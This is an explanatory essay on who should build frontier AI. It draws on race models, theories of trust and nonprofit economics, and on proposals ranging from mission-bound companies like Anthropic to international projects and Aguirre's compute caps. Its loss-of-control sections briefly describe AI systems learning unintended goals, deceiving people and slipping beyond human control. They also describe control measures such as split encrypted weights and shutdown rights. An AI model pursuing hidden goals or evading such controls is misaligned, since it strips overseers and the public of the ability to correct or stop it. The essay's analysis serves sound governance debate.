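# Should Advanced AI Be Built Only by Trustworthy Institutions?

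## Who builds advanced AI, and what makes an institution trustworthy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. In late 2026, private companies build nearly all of it. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts in nearly every field. Many people who work on AI safety think such systems could cause a catastrophe, and some conclude that only institutions with good reason to be careful should build them. They disagree about which institutions those are. Some favour companies with a binding public mission, while others favour a national government, public laboratories or a joint project between several countries. Critics of the whole idea think choosing a developer is itself the dangerous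 step, and would rather have companies compete under ordinary law.

### The developers and what they spend

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, all American-owned, led in computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Computing power is only a rough guide to who has the best model, but many of the same companies lead in both. In October 2026 the analyst Patience (2026), writing in *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter, placed Meta's new model at the frontier beside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Universities and governments build few of these models. Industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, an annual Stanford survey. Public projects are far smaller. One example is Apertus, an open language model that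 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025.

The leading AI developers are close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. Amodei was explaining a delay to Anthropic's own next model, and a short gap makes a delay look like a bigger sacrifice, so one might discount this a little. But an independent measurement in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also shows a short gap, in this case for models whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.) The best such model for hacking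 tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

The cost of training keeps the number of developers small. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive training run to date (a training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data). As of July 2026, the estimate was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what OpenAI's GPT-4 cost in 2023. That may well be too low, because Epoch has estimates for only some models and the big developers disclose less about their models than they used to. Epoch's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, costs would have risen about sixtyfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026. Either growth has slowed or the data omit the most expensive runs, in which case the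 true figure is in the billions.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only a tenth of that on the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Spending has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. It also puts the up-front price of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. That is about four times what the US National Science Foundation spends in a year. The companies cannot cover such sums from profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that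 the largest of them plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and may be unable to raise it all by themselves. Whoever provides the rest of the money gains some influence over them.

Anyone who wants to choose who builds advanced AI has few builders to choose among. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a survey of possible institutions, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) judged that governance could concentrate on five to ten companies, because no academic group or start-up could raise the money. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, fewer than for any of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade. Belfield adds that the argument weakens if better algorithms make large training runs unnecessary, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

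But following the leading AI developers is much cheaper than being one. Z.ai spent about $216 million on research computing over the year that Denain and Wu examined, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. A follower can read publications, train on a leading model's output, or learn from the leader's success that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in how companies divide their spending, but the evidence was inconclusive, with only three companies to compare. Whatever the explanation, the gap in capability is short, so competitors will soon catch up to where a trustworthy leader is now unless somebody restrains them.

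### Misuse, loss of control and seizure of power

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system, deliberately or carelessly, to cause catastrophic harm. The usual example is a biological weapon. Few people have the skill to make one, but a sufficiently capable system could supply that skill. A developer that runs its model as an online service can refuse such requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut users off, but it can do none of this once someone steals the weights or it publishes them. Protection against misuse therefore depends heavily on security, which was poor as of 2024. Belfield reported that year that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. At that level, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The fifth level is meant to stop the intelligence services of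 leading states.

In a loss of control, the harm comes from the system itself. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and they have no dependable way to tell what goals it has learned. If a system much more capable than people pursued something its makers never intended, people might be unable to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would probably end in human extinction. Many other researchers share the worry but are less confident. Good intentions don't help much here, because a kind developer can be just as mistaken about its model as a greedy one. An institution can contribute skill, testing and a willingness to stop. *What an international project to develop AGI should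 look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that being able to pause even for a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

The third danger is that the people in charge of a powerful system use it to seize power permanently. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check, and the head of a government or a company could exploit this. Forethought designed its proposed project to prevent even the project's strongest member, the United States, from doing so. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founding countries, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two thirds of those countries. The leaders of every founding country could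 also shut down the data centres.

A developer that guards its weights perfectly and keeps its models perfectly obedient has dealt with misuse and loss of control, but it is also ideally placed to seize power. The best choice of developer therefore depends on which danger is being considered. Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures on each of these dangers and on war between great powers. They rate a US government project low for misuse but high for the lock-in of a bad regime, and private development with little regulation high for misuse and middling for lock-in. They rate both high for loss of control. These ratings are two researchers' judgements, and other people would rate the futures differently, but anyone who calls an institution "safer" still has to specify which danger they mean.

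### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or institution, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or institution. People often misjudge who is trustworthy. They trust swindlers, for example, and refuse vaccines from competent doctors. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has built much of her work on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, beginning with her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002. She thinks the common call to "rebuild trust" is misguided, because more trust is no improvement if the people who receive it don't deserve it. We should want people to place and refuse trust well. To do that, they have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, since one can sensibly trust a schoolteacher to teach a class but not to fly a plane.

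O'Neill's list describes what a trustworthy party is like but does little to explain why anyone would be like that. The American political scientist Russell Hardin is more useful on that question. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) he defined trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you on some matter when I think you have a reason of your own to take my interests into account, typically because you want our relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers has more of a reason to do this than one at a railway station whom travellers visit once. Hardin's condition is stricter than an overlap of interests. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, but neither gives any weight to the other's welfare. AI developers are in a similar position with regard to extinction. Their staff would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to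 take some care, but not necessarily as much as everyone else would want.

Hardin concluded that most citizens cannot trust a government, in his sense of the word, because they know too little about what officials want and have too slight a relationship with them. At best, they can have grounds for expecting it to behave well. The same surely holds for members of the public and AI companies.

If people are trustworthy because they need the relationship to last, as his account holds, they lose that reason when they stop needing it. A company needs customers and staff, and an elected government needs voters, taxpayers and soldiers, but a body in sole control of superintelligence might need none of them.

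### Ability, motive and durability

O'Neill's and Hardin's accounts together provide three tests for an institution. It must be able to act safely, which is what O'Neill means by competence. It must have reason to act safely, which is what Hardin's account adds. And it must still have reason to do so when caution requires sacrifice, which is reliability under the conditions that matter most. Honesty allows people outside the institution to apply these tests. An institution could in principle be both careful and secretive, but nobody outside could tell that it was careful.

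A blood bank, for example, needs both the ability and the motive to supply safe blood. Its ability depends on whether its laboratories and staff can detect infected blood and treat what they cannot test. Its motive depends on where its money and donors come from. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood gives donors a reason to hide illness and gives the businesses that buy from them a reason not to check carefully. A voluntary service would seem to do better on motive.

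In the spring of 1985 the managers of France's national blood transfusion centre, a non-profit body under state supervision, knew that HIV had contaminated their stock of clotting products for haemophiliacs. Heat treatment killed the virus, and foreign suppliers could provide treated products, but the centre went on distributing the old stock for months. A Paris court convicted its director in 1992. The centre existed to serve patients, yet it failed them when caution meant writing off its stock and paying for imports. Private ownership did not prevent the same failure. The New York Times reported in 2003 that Cutter Biological, a division of the drug company Bayer, had kept selling untreated clotting products in Asia and Latin America for over a year after it introduced a treated version in 1984.

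Observers can inspect an institution's ability in ordinary times, and to some extent its motives. Durability is much harder to judge in advance, because until caution requires a large sacrifice, an institution that would make it looks the same as one that wouldn't. For AI developers, the sacrifice is mostly losing ground to rivals, and with rivals a few months behind, they would lose it quickly.

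### Owning, directing and regulating

People who call for "public control" of AI may mean public ownership, direction, or regulation of its developers. Owning a developer means holding its shares or assets, which usually brings the right to appoint its leaders and take its profits. Directing it means deciding what it builds, how fast, and when it releases the result. Regulating it means setting limits from outside on what it may do. A state can do one of these without the others. For example, it may own a company but leave decisions to its managers, or specify every product of a weapons manufacturer in which it owns no stake.

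Belfield's survey separates regulating AI from developing it. Under regulation, the government would build nothing itself. Companies would at first have to notify it before a large training run, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps obtain approval. They would also have to meet rising security standards, admit auditors to their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Eventually, a regulator might decide whether a model could be sold. The government could deny advanced chips to any company that refused to comply. Belfield treats a project in which the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together as a separate institution with its own merits. In Forethought's scheme, member governments hold most of the shares and cast all the votes, while one or more companies develop the AI under contract.

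Regulating, owning and directing AI development can overlap. A regulator that must approve every training run can veto any of them, and if it does so often enough it comes close to directing the work, though it still cannot order anyone to build a safer system. The distinction matters because each role requires a different ability. A regulator must be able to judge a model, an owner must be able to choose and dismiss the people in charge, and only whoever directs the work must know how to do it. Evidence that governments regulate aircraft well is therefore weak evidence that they would build AI well, and the failure of a state-owned company is no argument against inspecting private ones.

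Four proposals for who should build frontier AI have serious support. The first is a mission-bound company, whose charter, board or owners are arranged to put a public purpose ahead of profit. Advocates believe this can keep a private developer careful while it stays at the frontier. The second is a government project, owned or directed by one state. Supporters say only a state has the security services and the legitimacy for the job. The third is a public laboratory or a joint international project. Supporters of both want to remove the profit motive, and supporters of a joint project also want to stop any single country from controlling the result. The fourth is competition under law, which would leave development to rival companies and rely on regulators, courts and the rivals themselves to restrain each one.

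## The argument that safety depends on the developer's incentives

People who favour a mission-bound company, a government project or a joint project reason in much the same way:

1. A developer's choices change how likely a catastrophe is.
2. Outsiders cannot observe those choices, or specify the right ones in advance, well enough to control them by rules alone.
3. The developer's own incentives therefore largely decide them.
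4. Institutions differ in their incentives.
5. So frontier AI should rest with institutions whose incentives favour safety.

### What supports each step

Developers decide how long to test a model, how much computing power to spend on safety research, how well to guard the weights and whether to stop. Most people who take the danger seriously agree that these choices matter, though nobody knows how much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) borrows one set of guesses from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The guesses cover the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. The forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies go through that period at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

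The claim about rules is more contentious. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that it is generally intractable to write a contract that makes a person, a company or an AI system behave as intended. Companies find loopholes in laws, and legislators patch them. AI makes this harder because even its engineers cannot fully specify what a system must not do. It is also hard for a regulator to make a developer's staff curious about an odd test result, even though it can require the test.

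Yet many industries are hard to observe from outside and still fairly safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies don't all skimp on safety, since they also gain from reaching the market early. They answer that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. But much of that regulation came after disasters. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Bengio doubts that we would get many chances to fix the rules for a superintelligence. That seems right for the worst dangers, but less so for everyday misuse, where failures are smaller and regulators can learn from them.

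When rules leave a choice open, developers act on what they want and believe, and incentives affect both. Bengio cites fossil fuel companies and the climate as a case where profit conflicts with the public interest. He adds that when risks are this uncertain, developers easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. Conscience and professional pride also matter, and two companies with identical shareholders may behave quite differently. But the argument only requires that incentives shift behaviour on average.

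Institutions clearly differ in their incentives in general, but it is hard to show that the particular institutions that might build frontier AI do. A company answers to shareholders and a ministry to politicians, but both may badly want to build it first. Even if one institution clearly had better incentives, it wouldn't follow that it should build frontier AI, because it might be incompetent, use the technology to seize power, or be unable to restrain less careful rivals. Another option is to leave the developers in place and change their incentives, as Askell and colleagues think other industries have done.

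### An invented example

A developer's incentives can differ greatly from the public's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that delaying a model for further testing would cost the company $2 billion and the public, including the company's owners, $4 billion. The delay would also cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, to the public, which is more than the delay would cost. But the company is worth $1 trillion and cannot lose more than that, however much damage it does. Its own expected loss would fall by only 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would spend on the delay, so it doesn't wait.

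The company would wait only if the delay cut the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points, whereas the public would gain from any delay that cut it by more than 0.04. The thresholds differ because of an externality: most of the damage would fall on people other than the owners. Suing the company afterwards wouldn't close the gap, because the company cannot pay out more than it has. The possibility that the people in charge might die in the disaster adds little to their incentive to wait. If a thousand owners and managers each valued their life at $100 million, that would add only $100 million to the expected loss they avoid by waiting.

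An elected leader has no shares to protect, but may still have too little incentive to delay, because much of the damage could fall on foreigners. Suppose that the leader's country would suffer a quarter of the $10 trillion in damage but bear the whole cost of the delay. It would then pay $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so even a leader who served its citizens perfectly would not wait.

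Most leaders also want to stay in office. Suppose a disaster would end the leader's career but has only a one in four chance of striking before the next election. Waiting would then raise the leader's chance of staying in office by 0.025 percentage points. The delay could easily lose more votes than that, especially if a rival country took the lead. It could also lose none, since $4 billion is about $12 per American. The answer depends on what voters notice. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 of later damage. An elected leader may therefore have only a weak reason to wait, even without the company's particular reason to hurry.

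### The race model

The company in the example had no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

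A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win brings a gain of *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The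 gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and teams that hate each other (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

If every team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks than stronger ones. Each chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins, and its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, determines how careful it is. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader raises its safety only to that level. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) takes 30%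 of the possible precautions.

Putting *μ* = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

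More teams, more enmity and more information all usually raise the risk here. Information raises it because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether a cut would make any difference. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, teams are safer if they know all the capabilities than if each knows only its own. And when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

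The model has no variable for the kind of institution, but enmity (*e*) comes close. A developer that wants the technology to go well, whoever builds it, has an *e* near 0. A world of such developers would be safe, but one of them among reckless rivals is in a much worse position. If *μ* = 2, nobody knows any developer's capability, and its single rival takes no precautions, a developer that insists on complete safety wins one race in eight, and the other seven end in disaster. If it takes only two thirds of the possible precautions, it wins more often, and the chance of a good outcome rises from 12.5% to about 15%. So even a developer with perfect motives has a reason to skip some precautions against a reckless rival, and developers with worse motives can give the same reason.

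### Luck, reaction and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, and wins everything. They also assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that each team chooses its precautions once and cannot adjust them in response to the others. Later authors have dropped these assumptions, and the finding about information has held up least well.

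*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so that the stronger of two states usually wins but not always. In the model, states that learn they are far apart in capability have less reason to cut precautions, while states that learn they are level cut them drastically. When small leads nearly always decide the race, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Otherwise, it is safer. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser affects safety.

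Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's capability gets ahead of it. When this danger is low, the companies only race. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can slow to the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can occur. Both companies would prefer restraint, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. This is roughly the reverse of the 2013 result, and it seems more relevant to companies that watch each other's releases month by month. Fudenberg and Koh also note that companies would find restraint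 easier to sustain if they cared about society's losses as well as their own, which directly supports the premise that incentives matter.

A developer's incentive to be careful depends a good deal on who suffers when things go wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a disaster as ruining only the developer that ignored safety, which removes the externality. But a large enough prize can outweigh even a danger that the developer bears entirely itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two companies in which each either always plays safe or always cuts corners, and cutting corners can wipe out a company's own winnings. With the prizes used there, both companies cut corners unless the risk of ruin is above about 51%. Between about 51% and 92%, both playing safe and both cutting corners are stable outcomes. Above about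 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies dividing scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that adding companies increases both speed and risk. Past a certain number, companies keep racing even though they would expect to lose more than they gain by reaching AGI. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This might explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

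Gan illustrates the size of these effects with a hypothetical scenario, whose numbers are not estimates. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. All three lose everything in a catastrophe, but each counts only its own third of the danger it creates, and each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. When they choose separately, they spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the dangerous period in 18 months and run a 75% risk. If they chose a common speed to maximise their joint gains, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If the scenario instead starts from a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The calculations leave out losses to the public, so the companies would slow down this much purely out of self-interest if they could decide together.

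A single company that slows down achieves much less. When one of the three almost stops capability research, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Relying on rules alone also has limits, because developers can compensate in other ways. If all three must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. But the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

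Openness is a good test of how far to trust such models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom warned that publishing code and scientific ideas could bring competitors so close together that anyone who used a time-consuming safety method would lose. In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately slows companies to the coordinated pace, because nobody can get ahead. The two disagree mainly because Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, which leaves them close together but still able to pull ahead, as Bostrom feared.

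None of these papers measured how companies, ministries or charities differ in practice. Their models suggest that a developer's incentives depend on its situation as well as on who owns it. A charity in a close race has much the same reason to hurry as a company. Choosing a well-motivated developer is therefore likely to help most if that developer has a long lead, or if someone also restrains its rivals.

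### Contract failure

If owners profit from cutting precautions that outsiders cannot see, one remedy is a nonprofit, which has no owners. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic account of when this works in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). In most markets, buyers can compare what they received with what the seller promised, and go elsewhere if they feel cheated. But a donor who pays a relief agency to feed people in a distant country has little idea whether the food arrived. Families who choose a nursing home for a confused parent face a milder version of the problem. Hansmann called this contract failure, because an owner can increase profits by quietly supplying less than the contract promised.

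A non-profit is not allowed to pay any surplus it earns to the people who control it. Its managers could cheat as easily as an owner could, but they would gain less from cheating. Hansmann argued that this is why people turn to non-profits for services whose quality they cannot judge.

Some of this applies to AI, because a customer can tell whether a model writes good code but not whether the developer skipped a safety test or ignored a worrying result. But Hansmann's buyers want the quality they cannot see, while many AI buyers have no special interest in safety, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Even a customer who could inspect two models perfectly might buy the cheaper and more dangerous one. This is an externality, and it would remain even if every contract worked. The relief donor is a closer match, since the donor pays for a benefit to strangers. A philanthropist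 who funds a careful AI laboratory does the same, and has good reason to insist that it be a non-profit.

A ban on paying out profits also removes only one motive. Teams in the race models want to be first, and the prize need not be money. Researchers at a non-profit may want fame or the chance to shape what AI becomes, and the managers of the French blood centre went on distributing infected products even though it had no shareholders. Non-profits also cannot sell shares, which Hansmann recognised makes it hard for them to grow. This may rule out the non-profit form for a frontier developer that needs tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm in 2019, largely to raise money. Contract failure seems a better argument for non-profit safety testers than for non-profit frontier developers, because testing is cheaper and just as hard for outsiders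 to judge.

### If nobody knows how to make it safe

Good incentives help a developer that knows how to be careful. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that no developer knows how to be careful with AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks a race between developers or countries to build such a system would determine only who lost control first. We could neither understand nor predict the system, he argues, so we could not control it, whether a company or a government built it.

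Aguirre therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from building it. They would track the computing power used for AI and set hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. They would also hold developers strictly liable, even without negligence, for harm from systems with the most dangerous combination of properties. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers could keep building "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or stays under firm human control. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, he argues that such tools would deliver most of what people want from AI, if more slowly. He concedes that slower medical progress would be a real loss, but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence built later, whereas a failed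 one might leave no one alive.

This objection challenges the first step of the argument. If every way of building superintelligence ends badly, it hardly matters whether the developer is careful. Bengio agrees that nobody currently knows how to make such systems behave as intended, but he thinks researchers might find out, and he wants a massive collective effort to do so. Aguirre's stronger claim, that such systems are uncontrollable by nature, is harder to establish. Even if a system is more capable than its makers, it doesn't follow that they could never have given it goals they would approve of.

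Supporters of trustworthy developers can reply that incentives also affect whether a developer decides to build at all. An institution that stays careful even when caution puts it at a disadvantage would not build something it had no idea how to control. On this reading, the argument from incentives only compares possible developers. It doesn't show that even the best of them is good enough, or imply that anyone should build superintelligence now. The reasoning is sound, but it's optimistic about institutions. An organisation with thousands of staff, vast data centres and a mandate to build AGI has strong reasons to decide that AGI has become safe.

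A ban would still need trustworthy institutions to set the caps, inspect the data centres and resist pressure to make exceptions. Keep the Future Human favours publicly chartered bodies for developing some tool AI, and Aguirre allows that humanity might eventually choose to build something more powerful, once the science and the governance are ready. The question of who should build it would then come up again.

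In Gan's model, delay reduces the danger only because safety researchers make progress during it. If they learn nothing, going slower means living longer with dangerous systems, and even companies that coordinated would not slow down. But Gan assumes that the companies eventually build the system. Under Aguirre's proposal, nobody builds it if the research never succeeds.

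## The case for companies bound to a safety mission

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to create a mission-bound company. They expected others to build advanced AI regardless, and thought the outcome would be better if some of the builders were careful. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have much effect on how AGI turned out, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

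### Why a careful company might want to lead

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest recent version of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" whose odds nobody can change. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks a company that makes these choices well and gets others to copy them could leave the world safer than if the company had never existed.

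Working at the frontier gives safety researchers access to the systems that matter. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. That is a good reason for safety researchers to work with the best models, but a weaker reason for them to build those models, since a developer can also give outsiders access. However, the developer decides whether to do so.

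A frontier company also has some influence over the law. If it asks for a rule that would bind it too, its rivals cannot easily persuade legislators that the rule is unworkable. Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, and now wants a federal law that would let the government block dangerous models. But a rich company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of trying to bend regulation to its advantage.

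### The race to the top

Amodei hopes to influence other companies through a "race to the top", in which developers copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and reputation. His best example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because they admired one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders judge the whole industry.

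Some of the evidence fits this account. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. Companies can also follow one another in weakening safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to allow itself to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

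The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story, but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race too, and that even the practices it wants them to copy are far from good enough. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz thinks makes leading harder to justify.

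Whether a safety-focused company should join the race to build advanced AI depends heavily on how it affects its rivals. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would be wrong to drop out. But if a company has only a one in four chance of getting there first, and its rivals behave as they would have anyway, its entry raises the overall chance of success from 60% to 65%. If its entry makes rivals hurry, so that AI built by them has only a 53% chance of going well, the overall chance falls slightly below 60%, and the company should have stayed out. If they instead copy its methods and that 53% becomes 65%, the overall chance is about 69%. Because the rivals are three times as likely to get there first, making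 them one percentage point safer does as much good as making the company three points safer. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a company's entry makes its rivals hurry or how much they copy its safety methods.

### What a public benefit corporation can and cannot do

The argument also depends on the company staying careful. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Public benefit status gives directors legal cover to give up large profits for the public's sake, a choice that directors of an ordinary company might have to defend in court against their own shareholders.

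But the law permits these companies to be careful more than it requires it. Under Delaware law, courts accept almost any balance that directors strike, if the directors are well informed and have no personal interest in the outcome. Only shareholders, not the people a disaster would harm, can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company those shareholders need about $2 million worth of shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove the public purpose if the board proposes it.

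Anthropic also has considerable freedom in how it assesses its own work. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the assessment is mostly the company's own. Investors might nevertheless take its public benefit status seriously. Before the company went public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value its shares less because of that status. Such a discount would be reassuring, because it would mean that investors expected Anthropic to give up some profit.

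So the status is useful to directors who already want to be careful, and it matters a great deal who chooses them.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014, then spent years seeking more independence from it. The sale gave the London laboratory money and computing power that it could hardly have found elsewhere. As part of the deal, the founders had asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had later sought a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

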